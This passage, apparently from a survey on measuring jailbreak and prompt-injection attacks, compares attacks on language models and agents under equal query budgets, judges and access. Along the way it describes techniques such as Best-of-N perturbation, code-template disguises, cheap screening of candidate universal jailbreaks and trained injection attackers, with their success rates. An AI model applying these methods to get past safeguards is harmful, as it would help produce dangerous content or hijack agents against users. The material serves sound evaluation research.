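The attacker did better on GPT-6-Luna than on Terra itself, so a newer victim isn't necessarily harder to attack. Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD was specially trained to resist adaptive injections, but the attacker still succeeded against it in nearly half of single attempts.

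A low success rate on a new victim can be enough to start another round of training. When Yin and colleagues continued training the Terra attacker on Muse Spark 1.2, a model from Meta, its success rate per attempt rose from 14.2% to 61.9%. The new attacker also succeeded in 45.4% of attempts on the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, without training on it, compared with 6.7% for the previous attacker.

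An attacker can also reuse a single adversarial text instead of an attacker model. Chen and colleagues took AutoInject suffixes from five banking task pairs on GPT-5-nano and tried them on eight pairs from all four AgentDojo environments. The average suffix succeeded on 48.3% of pairs on GPT-4o-mini and 55.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 10.0% on GPT-5-nano. An RL-Hammer attacker trained on 114 banking tasks succeeded on 25.0%, 0.0% and 25.0% of pairs on the same three models, respectively. Both of its successes on GPT-5-nano were on banking tasks, like those it was trained on.

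That comparison favours AutoInject. The researchers chose the five source pairs where AutoInject had succeeded most often, and gave RL-Hammer 3,900 queries, or about 34 per training task. In RL-Hammer's own experiments, each goal received 320 attempts on the main victim. Each run also had only eight test pairs, so one more or one fewer success changes its result by 12.5 percentage points.

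## Simple baselines and equal attack budgets

Most of the attacks described so far make several attempts on each target, and some make thousands. Extra attempts raise the success rate of any attack, even one that resubmits the same prompt unchanged. To find out what a method adds, researchers have to compare it with a simpler attack that is given the same number of attempts.

### Repeating an unchanged request

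The simplest baseline is to send the original request repeatedly, each time in a fresh conversation. A language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its computed probabilities, so it may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always gives the same reply, so asking again achieves little. Ollama, a program for running open models, uses a temperature of 0.8 by default.

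Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used that default to send 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B with no jailbreak added. None of the requests succeeded when sent once, but half got at least one reply that a judge model counted as harmful when each was sent 100 times. An attack that makes 100 attempts per request on this model therefore has to beat a 50% success rate.

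The formula for repeated attempts given earlier shows how quickly extra tries add up. If each of $K$ independent tries works with probability $p$, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

| Number of tries | 1% chance per try | 0.1% chance per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 90 | 59.5% | 8.6% |
| 392 | 98.1% | 32.4% |

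The prompt is no better on the 392nd try than on the first.

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of working and that no outcome affects another. This is reasonable for one request repeated in fresh conversations with the same settings, but not for a whole set of requests, because some are much harder than others. Putting the set's average success rate into the formula therefore overstates what repetition can do. Suppose half the requests in a test have a 2% chance per try and the other half have no chance. The average is 1%, for which the formula gives a success rate of 98% after 392 tries, but the actual rate would be about 50%.

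Adaptive attacks such as PAIR and TAP break the assumption in another way, because they use each failure to write the next prompt. If $p_k$ is the chance that attempt $k$ works, given that all the earlier ones failed, the formula becomes

$$1-\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-p_k).$$

The attacker hopes that $p_k$ will rise as the search gathers information about the victim, but it can also fall, for example when the attacker model starts repeating itself. The success rate on the first attempt is therefore a poor guide to the success rate within 100 attempts, and researchers have to measure both.

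Repetition achieves much less against current commercial models, at least in small numbers. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent 360 unchanged requests about cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass casualties to four models, ten times each. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful reply to 15 of the requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for one each. Claude Fable 5 gave none, because a filter blocked every request before the model could reply. Developers guard these subjects more closely than most, and ten tries are too few to show what several hundred would achieve.

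### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling is repetition with small random changes to the prompt. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, introduced it as an attack with three steps:

1. Alter the request at random, by scrambling letters, switching capitals and changing some characters, while keeping it readable.
2. Send the altered request to the victim and have a classifier grade the reply.
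3. Stop if the reply is harmful. Otherwise start again from the original request, up to $N$ times.

Best-of-N needs no surrogate, attacker model or output probabilities, and it does not use failed attempts to guide later ones. With $N$ set to 10,000, it succeeded on 89% of 159 requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With $N$ set to 100, the success rates were 50% and 41%, respectively. A single unmodified request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time. These models are now old, but Best-of-N is still a common baseline.

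The random changes do help. With 500 tries each, Best-of-N succeeded 22 times as often as plain repetition on GPT-4o and 3.5 times as often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the successful prompts weren't reliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent them again, only about 20% of the replies were harmful. Each change seems to raise or lower the chance of success, and a long run is likely to include a few changes that make it fairly high.

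An attacker can also ask for several replies to each altered prompt. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, treats the number of alterations, $N$, and the number of replies to each, $M$, as separate budgets. If $p_{b,a}$ is the chance that alteration $a$ of request $b$ works on one try, then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N,M)=\Big\langle 1-\big[\big\langle(1-p_{b,a})^{M}\big\rangle_a\big]^{N}\Big\rangle_b,$$

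where the angle brackets stand for averages over alterations and over requests.

For a fixed number of replies, using a new alteration of the request each time is at least as likely to succeed as reusing one. Suppose half the alterations work 20% of the time and the rest never work. Two different alterations give a 19% chance of at least one success, while two replies to the same alteration give 18%. However, Biroli found that asking for several replies to the same prompt can use less computation, possibly because the victim model has to process each prompt only once. The best attack therefore depends on whether the attacker is limited by the number of replies or by computing power.

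The two papers disagree about how success grows with $N$. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law, $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})=aN^{-b}$, to the first 1,000 tries and used it to predict success after 10,000. The predictions for text prompts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. Biroli argues that the growth isn't a true power law, because the exponent drifts as $N$ increases. His alternative uses five numbers to describe how difficulty varies among requests, and its predictions from up to 100 alterations remained accurate at 10,000. He tested it on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of to the text. It may therefore not describe attacks on commercial models as well.

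### Comparing 392 responses with one

Some published comparisons of attacks are misleading because the attacks were given unequal numbers of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study of Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies settings such as the temperature. The original study reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama-2-13B, compared with 0.31 for GCG.

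Generation Exploitation used 49 combinations of settings and took eight responses with each, or 392 per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising response for the judge to assess. GCG ran for 500 steps, but the judge assessed only the response to its final suffix. As the table above shows, a request with a 1% chance per try would almost certainly succeed within 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 responses, by using the suffixes from 392 of its steps.

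They then tested whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable by sampling 49 responses to each of 100 requests with every combination of settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for at least one success in 49 still rose with temperature.

This can happen because a higher temperature spreads the chances of success more evenly across requests. Suppose it lowers one request's chance per try from 50% to 47% and raises another's from zero to 3%. The average is unchanged, and the first request is still almost certain to succeed within 49 tries, but the second now has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

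In another test, they sent 160 unchanged requests to Llama-2-7B 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study tried 17 jailbreaks on the same model, with about 50 attempts each. The best, the template and random search developed by Andriushchenko's team, reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the jailbreaks apparently did worse than resending the unchanged request.

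Many of the 160 requests were harmless, so the 83% is less alarming than it sounds. One request asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules. Llama-2-7B had answered 31% of the 160 requests when asked only once.

They set out two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first, *conceptual coherence*, requires the two rates to estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. Comparing the best of 392 responses with a single response fails it too.

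The second condition, *measurement validity*, is that each rate measures what it is supposed to measure. The requests must represent the harmful behaviour under study, and the judge must recognise that behaviour. The 160 requests fail this condition if the aim is to measure how often a model gives dangerous help.

Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the attack budget can reverse which of two attacks looks stronger. They compared DeepInception, a fixed template that wraps a request in a story, with a rewriting attack in which the target model repeatedly rephrases the request. On Vicuna-7B, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each, while rewriting succeeded on 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When they gave DeepInception five responses per request and limited rewriting to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception's success rate rose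 to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%. The second test gave rewriting fewer starting points as well as fewer responses, so we can't tell from it how much of the reversal came from the number of attempts alone.

Using the same requests and judge for every attack doesn't make a comparison fair if the attacks have different budgets. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 attacks with a common judge but left each with its own default budget. On GPT-5.1, attacks that sampled many prompts succeeded 50.9% of the time on average, compared with 26.8% for attacks guided by the victim's replies. On GPT-4, the guided attacks did better, with 71.5% compared with 45.0%. The victim evidently matters, but the unequal budgets make it hard to tell which approach is better on either model. An attack's implementation can also add attempts. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt one attack,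 its success rate rose from 68% to 88%, partly because their version retried more persistently.

### How the judge changes the result

Nguyen and colleagues assessed eight attacks on three open models with three judges. The keyword check counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The classifier is a model trained on human preferences between answers. The third judge is Qwen3-30B, following written instructions from an earlier benchmark called StrongREJECT. It rates how specific and how convincing a reply is, $s$ and $c$, from 1 to 5, and combines them as

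$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply succeeds if $z$ is above 0.5. The table shows the average success rates of five of the attacks.

| Attack | Keyword check | Classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a rare language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
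| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation had the highest success rate of all eight attacks with the first two judges and the lowest with Qwen3. The researchers read 50 of the final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a reply passes the keyword check because it contains no refusal, but it doesn't answer the request.

The judges can't be ranked from lenient to strict, because the classifier rejected every DeepInception reply while Qwen3 accepted more than a third. Qwen3's ratings may also be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to check them against, and Qwen3 also wrote the prompts for persuasive rewording, the attack it rated highest. In the test that repeated each request 100 times, the success rate was 100% according to the keyword check, 50% according to Qwen3, and about 42% according to the researchers'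 own informal reading.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe the effect of a judge's errors with a formula. If an attack's true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate for single responses is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR})=\mathrm{TPR}\times\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-\alpha),$$

where the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. Suppose the true rate is 50% on two victims. On one, the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly accepts 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. On the other, the figures are 76% and 16%, and the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both victims, yet one looks considerably safer than the other.

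Commonly used judges do differ this much. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) checked several against 2,000 replies they had labelled by hand. The judge from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, missed 18% of successes and counted 4% of failures as successes. The judge from JailbreakBench, a similar set, missed 42% of successes and counted 3% of failures as successes. At those error rates, an attack with a true success rate of 50% would score 43% with the first judge and 30.5% with the second.

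Repeated sampling makes a judge's false positives more damaging, because one mistake is enough to count the whole request as a success. If a judge wrongly counts 4% of harmless replies as successes and its errors are independent, it will make at least one such mistake in 100 harmless replies 98% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster on certain kinds of reply, so the true figure is probably lower. The risk is still a good reason to read every apparent success, as Hughes and colleagues did.

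### Fair-ASR: counting calls to the victim

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, propose a protocol that gives every attack the same number of calls to the victim. Each response counts as one call, including refusals, blocked replies and responses produced while the attack is warming up. Ten responses to one batched request count as ten. If $s_i(B)$ is 1 when the attack succeeds on request $i$ within $B$ calls and 0 when it doesn't, the success rate over $n$ requests is

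$$\mathrm{ASR@}B=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(B).$$

Plotting the success rate for every budget up to $B$ shows how quickly an attack succeeds as well as how often. The protocol counts calls to the attacker model separately, because an attacker can run that model privately, without rate limits or the risk of a ban.

The researchers tested 11 attacks on five models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of gpt-oss (OpenAI's open model) and GPT-4o. The table gives average results on 200 HarmBench requests with up to 100 calls each. An attack with a fixed set of templates stops when it has tried them all.

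| Attack | How it produces prompts | Success rate | Average victim calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Attacker model | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | 8 templates | 90.7% | at most 8 |
| CipherChat | 5 encodings | 88.5% | at most 5 |
| Best-of-N | Random changes | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | Attacker model | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | Attacker model | 65.9% | 48.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Attacker model | 61.7% | 51.2 |
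| PAIR | Attacker model | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| GPTFuzzer | Attacker model | 43.7% | 62.4 |
| AutoDAN | Attacker model | 27.7% | 80.4 |
| DeepInception | 8 templates | 24.1% | at most 8 |

Two sets of fixed prompts and a method that alters letters at random did better than six of the seven attacks that use an attacker model. A single CodeAttack template, which disguises the request as a programming task, succeeded on 62% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B on the first call. PAIR and Best-of-N still had lower success rates after ten calls.

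The ranking of two attacks also depended on the call budget. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100, a gap of only nine requests out of 200. The ranking also reversed on 100 JailbreakBench requests, averaged over all five victim models. TAP led by 36.4% to 27.2% after five calls, the two tied at 30, and Best-of-N led by 78.6% to 71.6% after 100.

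The results also depend on the attacker model. He and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, for every attack that needed one. Replacing it with a Mistral model of similar size raised AutoDAN's success rate on HarmBench from 27.7% to 49.0%, but the rates for most other attacks changed by about five points or less. TAP and PAIR might do better with a much larger attacker model, but the study didn't test one. It also ran the victim models at a temperature of zero, where repeating an unchanged request is nearly useless, so it didn't include repeated requests as a baseline.

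Attacks that make fewer calls to the victim can use the attacker model more. The next table shows how many victim calls an attack needed to reach a given success rate on Llama-3.1-8B, followed by the average number of attacker-model calls it had made by then.

| Attack | 60% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 victim, 17.5 attacker | 4 victim, 30.3 attacker |
| TAP | 8 victim, 16.6 attacker | 89 victim, 58.5 attacker |
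| Rainbow Teaming | 11 victim, 7.5 attacker | 82 victim, 20.0 attacker |
| PAIR | 13 victim, 7.1 attacker | not reached |

ReNeLLM uses a filter to check each rewritten request before sending it. If the filter no longer classifies the text as harmful, the attacker model tries again. This keeps weak prompts away from the victim but can take many attacker calls. The totals leave out calls to the filter and the judges.

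Simple attacks were much weaker on newer commercial models. With a limit of 20 calls and GPT-4o as the judge, CodeAttack succeeded on 33% of requests against GPT-5, 11% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the same order, the rates were 7%, 2% and 12% for Best-of-N and 50%, 12% and 43% for TAP. The change of judge is unlikely to explain CodeAttack's lower rates, since it succeeded on 86% of requests against the smaller gpt-oss model with the same judge.

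Combining simple methods worked better. ReCode, the researchers' own attack, rewrites the request once in milder language, alters some characters and places the result in a programming template. Within 20 calls it succeeded on 85% of requests against GPT-5, 80% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 46% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each attempt uses one call to the attacker model and one to the victim, and attacks on GPT-5 averaged 7.2 calls to each.

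### Calls, computation, tokens and dollars

The number of calls to the victim model is easy to check, applies to every attack that queries the victim, and reflects the limits that providers impose. But it is only one of several ways to measure the resources an attack uses, and all of them are incomplete.

| Unit | What it measures well | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Victim calls | Exposure to rate limits and bans | Length of prompts and replies, work by other models |
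| Computation | Total work by all models, on any hardware | Number of victim calls, and the cost of closed models |
| Tokens | Length of prompts and replies | Price differences between models |
| Dollars | What an attacker pays at current prices | Free models, labour and the attacker's existing tools |

Two attacks that make the same number of calls can use very different numbers of tokens. Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. The combination needed 274 calls to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Best-of-N alone needed about 6,000. Its prompts were much longer, so it reduced tokens by a smaller share than calls.

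Boreiko and colleagues measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a model performs. They tested the random search from Andriushchenko's team against two filters that block unnatural text. The first filter uses how common each pair of neighbouring tokens is, and the second uses a language model's probabilities. The attack succeeded on 62% of requests against each filter, but the median successful search took about $5.2\times10^{16}$ FLOPs against the first and $2.3\times10^{17}$ against the second, more than four times as many. A researcher with a small computing budget could have stopped too early and concluded that the second filter was safer.

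FLOPs are less useful for commercial models, because providers don't publish how much computation each reply takes. He and colleagues add that two attacks can use equal computation even though one sends far more prompts to the victim model and is therefore easier for the provider to notice.

Matching attack budgets within one study doesn't make its results comparable with another study's, however the budgets are measured. For PAIR on Llama-3.1-8B, Boreiko and colleagues report a success rate of 4% and He and colleagues report 79.5%. The first study put safety instructions in the system prompt, and the two studies used different judges and attacker models.

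Timm and colleagues estimated the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and tested 1,000 random combinations on commercial models in July 2026. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They divided the money spent by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which gave an average of $58 each on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

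An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so they also estimated the cost of finding the first. Leaving out a correction for near-duplicates, it is roughly

$$\text{price per query}\times\text{queries per candidate}\times\text{candidates tried}.$$

The second factor depends on how the attacker tests each candidate jailbreak. A careful attacker first tries it on eight requests and, only if at least half of those succeed, runs the 103 requests needed to confirm that it is universal. For chemical weapons on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimated cost was $307 with the short test first and about $3,300 without it. The model and the jailbreaks were the same, so the dollar figure depends partly on how efficiently the attacker tests candidates.

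For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is a lower limit. If a universal jailbreak exists for one of the five areas, the researchers are 95% confident that finding it would cost at least $14,200. This figure applies only to someone who searches combinations of these techniques in the same way. The test left out attacks that adapt to the victim model's replies, so it doesn't show what finding a jailbreak by other means would cost.

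None of these units includes the work of inventing the techniques. An experienced red-teamer (someone who tests systems by attacking them) also put together 500 combinations by hand for Timm and colleagues. On Grok 4.5, 77% of these were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The red-teamer's experience made each query far more productive, but the estimates of $58 and $278 don't include the cost of that experience or of the time spent collecting and adapting the 67 techniques.

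Fair-ASR also leaves out the effort of developing an attack, as He and colleagues acknowledge. It counts CodeAttack's eight templates as at most eight calls, however many drafts the researchers tried on other models first, and it treats ReCode's templates the same way. Like the effort of training an attacker model, this effort can be spread over many targets, but researchers usually record training queries and rarely record discarded drafts. Someone who copies a published template needs almost no development effort.

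## Comparing attacks that assume different access

Two attacks that make the same number of calls to the victim model can still differ in access. One may also have surrogate models, the user's exact request, or an attack model already trained against the victim. If that attack performs better, its method may be the reason, or the extra access may explain the whole gap.

Suppose an old attack has little access and a new one has more. If $r$ is the success rate, the gap between them has two parts:

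$$r_{\text{new, more}}-r_{\text{old, less}}=\big(r_{\text{new, more}}-r_{\text{old, more}}\big)+\big(r_{\text{old, more}}-r_{\text{old, less}}\big).$$

When a new attack has more access than an old one, the difference between their results has two parts. The first is what the new method adds when both attacks have the extra access. The second is what the old attack would gain from the extra access alone. Researchers who run only the two original attacks can measure the total difference but not either part. To separate the parts, they also need to run the old attack with the extra access.

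### The same surrogates for both attacks

Suya and colleagues ran this missing test on image classifiers in *SoK*. The older attack, Square Attack, makes small random changes to an image and uses the victim's confidence scores to decide which to keep. The newer attack, ODS-RGF, also uses the scores, but it chooses which changes to try using gradients from surrogate models. In its developers' comparison, ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as Square Attack, which had no surrogates.

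Suya's team then combined Square Attack with the same four surrogates in a simple attack called Hybrid-Square. For each image, it first makes an altered version that fools the surrogates and tries it on the victim. It runs Square Attack only if that version fails.

| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
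| Hybrid-Square | Four | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF used 1,075 fewer queries than the original Square Attack, which had no surrogate models. Adding surrogates to Square Attack reduced its query count by 2,200, so with equal access ODS-RGF needed 1,125 more queries than Square Attack.

Most images probably needed no search. If the rest took about 2,317 queries each, an overall average of 117 would mean that the surrogates' images fooled the victim about 95% of the time. Suya had published a similar combination before ODS-RGF appeared.

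An attack that uses more information can also do worse than one that uses less. In another test, the attacker had up to 100,000 queries to make a classifier give one particular wrong label, and saw its top label with a confidence score. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to this setting, and their version clearly beat the best existing attack designed for it. However, SignFlip, which uses only the label, did better than their version at most query budgets.

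An attacker who sees the score also sees the label and can run SignFlip, so the score can't have made the task harder, and the adapted attack must have used it poorly. Researchers who propose a score-based attack should therefore also compare it with attacks that ignore the scores. Seeing the scores for every label clearly helps. With 10,000 queries, attacks that saw them almost always succeeded, while the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time.

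### AutoInject and evolutionary search

Chen and colleagues also tried to equalise access when they tested AutoInject, which trains a separate attacker model for each pair of user task and attack goal. They compared it with an evolutionary search from Nasr and colleagues, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising injections. The original search used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the rewriting, allowed 800 queries and had access to the victim's full replies.

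Chen and colleagues compared AutoInject with an attack whose code isn't public, so they rebuilt that attack with AutoInject's more limited resources. Both attacks used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model to write the attack text, GPT-4o-mini as the critic, and up to 260 queries. Neither had access to the victim model's replies.

AutoInject and evolutionary search performed almost equally well on small open models. On Qwen3-4B, AutoInject succeeded on 42.5% of 80 task pairs and evolutionary search on 40.0%, a difference of two pairs. On Gemma3-4B, both succeeded on 35.0%. AutoInject did far better than evolutionary search on the 144 banking pairs with GPT-5-nano, which is harder to attack. The table also includes two other attacks that Chen and colleagues ran on the same pairs.

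| Attack | How it uses its queries | Success on GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | Rewrites promising suffixes | 13.9% |
| Random mutation | Replaces 30% of the best suffix's tokens at random | 16.0% |
| Untrained attacker model | Writes many suffixes and keeps the best | 17.36% |
| AutoInject | Trains the attacker model on the results | 36.57% |

The three attacks without training succeeded on similar numbers of pairs, differing by at most five, so evolutionary search did no better here than sampling from an untrained model. AutoInject's success rate was more than double theirs, which is good evidence that training makes better use of the same number of queries when the victim is hard to attack.

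Random mutation is an especially close comparison because it used AutoInject's own scoring formula. On the full benchmark, AutoInject's lead over it ranged from 2.9 percentage points on GPT-4.1-nano to 24.0 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest lead may be unreliable because the paper lists the same mutation result, 34.04%, for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

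The matched test doesn't show that AutoInject would beat the evolutionary search as Nasr's team designed it. A very small model may be too weak to rewrite injections well, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the original search probably benefited from using a stronger model to write injections. They also adjusted AutoInject's training settings for the two small victim models but, following the original paper, didn't tune the evolutionary search. AutoInject may also have had slightly more information. In the main tests, it received feedback on whether the agent finished the user's own task, while the description of the rebuilt search mentions only attack success and the critic's scores.

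### AutoInject and RL-Hammer

Chen and colleagues also compared AutoInject with RL-Hammer, without giving them equal access, to test how well a finished attack works on models it has never queried. Both attacks were trained on banking tasks with GPT-5-nano as the victim. An AutoInject run produces one suffix, which the attacker reuses unchanged. RL-Hammer produces an attacker model, which receives information about each new task and writes a text for it.

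AutoInject's limit of 260 queries is for making one suffix, while RL-Hammer's 3,900 queries cover its whole training run on 114 tasks, so the two figures that Chen and colleagues contrast are not directly comparable.

AutoInject's averages come from five task pairs with three random seeds each. Making those 15 suffixes could take up to $15\times260=3{,}900$ queries, as many as one RL-Hammer run. This total excludes the queries used to find the five most successful pairs. If the researchers found them by attacking all 144 banking pairs, that step could have taken up to 37,440 queries.

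One transfer test kept a single attack goal and varied the user's request across all 16 banking tasks. The other also varied the goal, using eight pairs of user request and attack goal from all four AgentDojo environments.

| Victim | One goal: AutoInject | One goal: RL-Hammer | Various goals: AutoInject | Various goals: RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 22.9% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
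| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 4.2% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 0.0% | 55.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | not reported | not reported | 10.0% | 25.0% |

AutoInject had the higher average in eight of the nine comparisons, though some gaps were tiny. With one goal, only the gap on GPT-4o-mini was statistically significant. With various goals, its lead was significant on four models according to the paper's text, but on only three according to its table.

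RL-Hammer did better than AutoInject on GPT-5-nano, the model both attacks had trained on, but only because of its results on the two banking pairs. Chen and colleagues left GPT-5-nano out of the one-goal test because RL-Hammer had trained on most of the tasks in that test. But AutoInject had a similar advantage, since two of its five source pairs used the goal being tested.

The transfer tests show that an attacker can make a fixed suffix on one model and use it to hijack agents running on other models without querying them. The tests can't establish that AutoInject's training method is better than RL-Hammer's, because that would require giving both methods the same training tasks, the same total number of queries and the same information about each new task.

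### Trained attackers on a small budget

Ma and colleagues compared AutoDojo with four earlier attacks, including RL-Hammer and PISmith, under the same query limit. AutoDojo searches for injections by counting how many sessions each one hijacks. Each attack could make as many trials on the victim as AutoDojo makes in six rounds, and for RL-Hammer and PISmith this limit applied to training. If every round tries its text once in each of the 389 test cases, six rounds come to about 2,300 trials, while PISmith's published schedule uses 44,800.

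With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, AutoDojo beat the earlier attacks against every defence except DRIFT and ROPE. It tied with PISmith on ROPE. The table also includes the fixed, hand-written injection, which needs no queries.

| Defence | Fixed injection | Best of the four earlier attacks | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 23.1% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 18.1% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 5.7% | 33.4% |
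| Progent | 8.2% | 5.1% | 7.7% |

In three of these four rows, the fixed injection beat all four earlier attacks, including the two trained ones. Against an undefended agent, a published template did better than either attack in the last two columns. A reader who saw only those columns could mistakenly credit AutoDojo with more than doubling the success rate.

RL-Hammer and especially PISmith did better with their published training budgets than in the matched test, which cut their training short. AutoDojo still led against eight defences, so the ranking changed little, but much of its lead in the matched test came from the other two attacks' shortened training.

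Even the matched test equalised only the number of trials. AutoDojo started from ready-made injections, including the fixed one in the table and texts from RL-Hammer, and its budget apparently doesn't include the queries RL-Hammer needed to produce those texts. AutoDojo also used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write its injections, while RL-Hammer and PISmith trained models with 8 and 4 billion parameters. When two DeepSeek models replaced Gemini, AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard fell only from 28.0% to 26.2% and 24.9%, so it doesn't depend on Gemini. But Ma and colleagues didn't test it with a model as small as those used by RL-Hammer and PISmith.

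PISmith trained its attacker for longer, but on office tasks that were not in the test. AutoDojo refined each injection on the same cases later used to measure its success, so this preparation was more relevant to the test.

### Better use of access and less need for it

A paper may claim that its new attack makes better use of a given kind of access, or that it needs less access than other attacks. These claims require different experiments.

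To show that one method uses access better than another, researchers keep the access fixed and change the method. The comparisons of Hybrid-Square with ODS-RGF and of AutoInject with random mutation both do this. AutoInject's matched test against evolutionary search also supports the claim that AutoInject uses access better, at least for small attacker models.

Researchers can show that an attack needs less access by removing some of its access and checking whether it still works, or by showing that it beats an attack with more access. AutoInject's transfer tests removed access by trying its suffixes on new models without feedback from those models. SignFlip beat an attack that had more access. AutoDojo's lead over PISmith's full training schedule suggests that AutoDojo needs fewer queries, provided that the attacker already has good injections to start from and a capable model to rewrite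 them.

Removing access can also show how much an attack relied on it. With access to log-probabilities, the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on every request against Llama-2-Chat. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested ready-made prompts from the same attack without running a new search. With 15 tries per request in both cases, these prompts succeeded on 2% of 100 requests to Llama 2, while the plain requests succeeded on 7%.

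One objection to giving every attack the same access is that it is unfair to an attack designed to work with little information. AutoDojo's attacker, for example, sees only a count of successes. If a test also gives every attack the agent's replies and the defence's scores, the results no longer reflect AutoDojo's ability to work without them.

Researchers can also equalize access by limiting every attack to what the most restricted setting allows, as Chen and colleagues did when they hid the victim model's replies from evolutionary search. An attack that works unusually well with little information will keep its advantage in that test. A second test, with more information available to every attack, shows which one a better-informed attacker should use, and this may still be the low-access attack. Even if the low-access attack loses the second test, it may be the best choice for someone who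 cannot get the extra information.

Researchers need to take some care when they limit a rival attack's access, because the attack may break if they just delete an input it was designed to use. Ma and colleagues had the opposite problem with TopicAttack, which normally uses no feedback. They gave it a feedback loop like AutoDojo's, ran it with and without the loop, and reported the higher result.

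### A procedure for matching access

These cases suggest a procedure for testing a new attack:

1. List everything each attack uses, in training and at attack time. This includes calls to the victim, what comes back, surrogates, other models, starting texts and knowledge of the user's request.
2. Give the baselines the same information and budget, and adapt them to use it. Include at least one simple baseline that ignores the extra information.
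3. Remove each extra source of information from the new attack in turn, and test it again.
4. Run an untrained attacker model with the same prompt, feedback and number of tries.

The list should also say what kind of system the researchers attacked. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025) looked at attacks reported to succeed against image classifiers more than 95% of the time in fewer than 1,000 queries. They ran attacks on commercial cloud services instead of local models and found the attacks less effective than the published results suggested.

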